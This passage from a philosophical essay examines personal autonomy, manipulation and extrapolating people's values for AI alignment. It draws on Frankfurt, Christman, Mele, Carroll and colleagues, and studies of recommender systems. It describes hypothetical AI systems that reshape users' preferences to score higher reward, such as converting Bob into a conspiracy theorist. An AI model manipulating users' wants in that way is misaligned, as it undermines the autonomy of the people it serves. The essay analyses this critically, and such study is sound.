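Frankfurt rejected conditions of this kind. In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), he argued that once a person identifies with what moves her, it doesn't matter what caused her to identify with it. Replying to John Martin Fischer in 2002, he accepted that, on his view, a manipulator could give someone a whole new character and she would be morally responsible for acting on it. He pointed out that we all owe our characters to circumstances we didn't control. But he made an exception for someone whom a manipulator controls continuously, like a puppet, because the events of such a life have no inherent connection to one another.

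He is right that nobody has an untouched history. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, reports that philosophers now agree that autonomy has social conditions and dispute only what those conditions are. Ruth's neighbour, whose parents brought her up to think for herself, didn't choose her upbringing either. If influence alone made a value somebody else's, nobody would own any values. Christman and Mele can accept this, since they object only to some kinds of influence.

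But Frankfurt was discussing responsibility. Beth may deserve credit for the book she writes and still be right, if she learns the truth, to complain that the dean chose her values. Frankfurt's view also has a worse consequence for extrapolation. An AI that defers to the present self will serve one set of values if it consults Beth on Monday and another if it consults her on Tuesday, so whoever changes her values on Monday night decides what the AI will do. Basing an extrapolation on the present self protects her from being replaced by a stranger afterwards, but not from anything done to her beforehand.

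### The test is an extrapolation too

Ruth has never asked herself how she came to admire obedience. To apply Christman's test, an AI has to work out how she would feel if she did, so it has to extrapolate her before it can tell whether her wish should guide the extrapolation. It also has to choose the conditions under which she reflects. If she reflects as she is now, she will judge her father by standards he taught her, and will probably conclude that he was strict because he loved her. If the AI first removes her fear of questioning him, she may be furious with him. The AI can't justify this by saying that she wants to lose her fear, because she thinks a daughter ought to fear her father. CEV makes this circularity worse because it starts from the person's own idea of wisdom, and Ruth thinks that a wise woman asks her husband.

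Yudkowsky's order of evaluation partly solves this problem because it puts facts first. Suppose Ruth's family says that her aunt left home and died in misery, but the aunt actually runs a bakery two towns away. The AI can tell the simulated Ruth this without relying on any view about how women should live. It also helps that Christman requires only minimal rationality. Ruth already accepts that people think better about other subjects, such as whether to sign a lease, when they have time and sleep and nobody is threatening them. The AI can apply the same conditions to her thinking about obedience. If she insisted that obedience was an exception, the AI could report what she would think with and without those conditions, but her own attitudes wouldn't show which answer was hers.

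Extrapolation also forms new attitudes. If the simulated Ruth reads and argues for ten years, her wishes in the third year depend on what happened in the first two. She may have picked up her anger at her father from a charismatic friend she met in the simulation. Christman's question applies to each of these attitudes, and if the AI answers it by simulating more reflection, that reflection produces new attitudes to which the question also applies.

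Mele's condition avoids this regress, because whether a change bypassed someone's capacities doesn't depend on what she would say about it. But it creates a problem for CEV, because an AI that makes a model of Fred less hateful by turning down his hatred directly does to the model what the dean did to Beth. Fred's case may be an exception, since he hopes to lose his hatred and so may be like someone who hired the brainwashers. But Ruth has the same kind of hope about her urge to answer back, so whether the exception is justified depends on the hope itself. The AI could instead simulate Fred talking to the elders and learning to let insults pass. If the simulated Fred failed, the AI would have learned that he couldn't have become less hateful by his own efforts.

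### An AI that shapes the wishes it serves

Nobody planned Ruth's upbringing to make her easy to please, but an AI's training may reward it for making its users that way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent a person's wants as a reward function that scores the AI's actions, and they let those actions change the function. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If the AI maximizes the sum of these scores, converting Bob breaks even after two steps, so it is the best policy over any longer period.

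Scoring everything by Bob's initial standards would prevent this only if the AI measured them before anyone converted him. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI measured them, it would keep him one and win him back if he lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. If violin lessons replace the conspiracy theories, for example, Bob is the boy who fought his lessons and grew up to love them. The mathematics can't show which Bob's wants are his own, just as the arrangement of Beth's values couldn't show whether hers were. The two stories differ in how Bob's wants arose. The violinist learned to hear something in the music, while the conspiracy theorist might have lost interest if somebody had shown him the evidence against the theories.

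They measure influence against how a person's wants would have developed without the AI. Kanwal and Tran admit that this baseline is inadequate for someone already heading into addiction or violence. It is also inadequate for Ruth, because telling her about her aunt would count as influence, while her family's daily influence would be part of the baseline.

CEV appears in the survey by Carroll and colleagues as an example of scoring outcomes by one privileged reward function, judged to be the correct one. Choosing that function is the difficult part, but acting on it can cause trouble too. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI could encourage him to become one, but he would then hate it. If his original ambition is the privileged function, the AI should keep him writing poetry even after he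 has lost that ambition. Anyone who extrapolates a person's values towards the self they wish to be therefore has to decide what to do when becoming that self would end the wish.

### Counsel and manipulation

Telling Ruth about her aunt looks like good advice, whereas secretly editing her values would be manipulation. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can define the difference precisely. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people call an action manipulated when they trace it back to somebody else's will instead of the agent's own. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the pressing seems to come from Bob. Byrnes thinks this picture treats a person's will as uncaused, and becomes harder to maintain the better someone can predict the person. He adds that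 people tend to use "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

Byrnes considers several substitutes. An AI could avoid changing people's values, but even true information changes what people want. It could offer information and be indifferent to what people end up wanting. He rejects this because an AI can't explain something difficult without caring whether its listener understands, and people's beliefs affect their desires. He also considers a standard of idealised reflection, under which an AI counsels a person when it moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited thought in good circumstances, and manipulates her when it moves her away. He finds this worth considering but isn't sure such reflection has a definite result. This standard would also reintroduce the circularity. If Ruth's extrapolation ended in greater obedience, sermons on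 obedience would count as counsel and a letter from her aunt as manipulation.

Mele's idea of bypassing doesn't require an uncaused will. The aunt's letter and the brainwashers' procedure would both cause Ruth to change, but she can read the letter, doubt it and throw it away. The case is harder if an AI could predict which letters she wouldn't throw away and in what order to send them. The AI would still be using her capacities for judgment, but they would have little effect on the outcome, and it isn't clear whether Mele should call that bypassing.

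### What a feed suggests to its reader

Recommendation systems already influence what people want to want. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's account to them, arguing that authenticity includes both acting on the desires one reflectively endorses, which Brown calls volitional alignment, and understanding what those desires are. He thinks social media systems do badly at volitional alignment because they rank posts mostly by predicted behaviour. In the simplified formula he reproduces, a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or been interrupted, and the system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown also describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants put binding limits on their own screen time without being rewarded for it.

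Feeds can also teach people something about themselves. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man long married to a woman, who notices how much of his feed is meant for LGBTQ+ users. He concludes that he behaves like one of them, and comes to want to present himself that way. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines. Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to an algorithm about their own minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that Hao and House took the recommendations as a reason to ask themselves a question, and so didn't defer to the algorithm.

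In Brown's other example, Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like one and pulls away from her relatives. But the system may have shown her this content because of her neighbourhood. Her decision to see less of her family is suspect under Christman's test, because she would probably disown it if she learned that this was why. Hao might also be seeing his content because he lives in a gay neighbourhood, but he already knew that he was attracted to men, so his new wish could survive the discovery. Franklin and colleagues cite a similar idea from the philosopher Colburn, who thinks covert influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand.

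Brown wants recommenders that explain their choices and let users control them. Explanations would help Farah, but control would help Ruth less, because she would ask for sermons on obedience and get them. Brown acknowledges a version of this problem. If House had fully controlled her feed, she might never have come across the playlists and storylines that made her wonder. He suggests that a system could tell users which groups they appear to resemble and ask if they want to see more. Ruth would say no, but she would at least have learned that other women like her were reading something else.

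### Serving the ideals people report

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are better served by a system that follows their ideals. They had 898 people rate posts of news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to, then trained models to predict both ratings from people's reactions to other articles. In the main study, 6,488 new participants each reacted to 42 posts and then received one recommendation. The system chose it in one of three ways: at random, by predicted actual preference, or by predicted ideal preference. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on 7-point scales.

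| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given the ideal recommendation also thought the company cared more about their interests, and said they would pay about 19% more for the service. Ten of Khambatta and colleagues' eleven preregistered predictions held up. All participants read their article whether they had chosen it or not, so the ratings don't come only from people who found it appealing. This is good evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people value. However, participants read only one article and answered a few questions straight afterwards, and the ideal recommendations still scored only around the middle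 of the scale.

It gives much less evidence about whether the ideals were the participants' own. Someone may say that she would ideally read about personal finance because she wants that interest to guide her, or because that is what she thinks a sensible person would say. The study also didn't look at where anyone's ideals came from. If Ruth had taken part and the system had sent her an article on how to be a more patient wife, she might have read it only because she had to, then felt better off and thought well of the company, and the study would have counted her as a success. Over a longer period, rewarding the system for high "better off" ratings would give it the incentive that Bob's AI had, to move people's ideals towards whatever it could easily supply.

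In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had people work out their values in conversation with a language model, GPT-3.5. They asked 21 people what counts as respectful behaviour by a character gathering apples among other people's orchards, and 9 people what a self-driving car should do when it must harm someone. Participants explained their reactions to a few examples. The model then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on and which others they might consider, and they replied. Afterwards each participant judged 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested how well the model could predict judgements it hadn't seen.

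With the reflective dialogue, the model was right about respect 68% of the time, compared with 59% for the same method without it. For the car, it was right 65% of the time with the dialogue and 53% without. Guessing would score about 50% in both cases. The car result is based on nine people. Simple neural networks reached 79% on the car, but they were trained on 30 judgements from each participant, while the dialogue method used only four to six examples from each person.

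Participants' definitions of respect changed during the conversations, and Blair and colleagues report that the model's suggestions contributed. They name five participants who revised their ideas after seeing its alternatives. They take this as a sign that reflection works, and it may be, since a suggestion can remind people of something they already cared about. But participants gave their 50 judgements after the dialogue. If the model's suggestions had led someone to adopt a new definition, its predictions would have become more accurate because it would have been predicting a view it had supplied. The version without dialogue had to predict the same judgements, which the conversation may have changed, without having taken part in that conversation.

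Researchers could separate these explanations in a follow-up study by recording each person's judgements before and after the dialogue, and having the model suggest randomly chosen features to some participants. If people tended to adopt whatever feature the model suggested, the dialogue would be supplying their values at least as much as uncovering them. The researchers could then apply Christman's test by telling participants which of their criteria had started as random suggestions and asking whether they still wanted to keep them.
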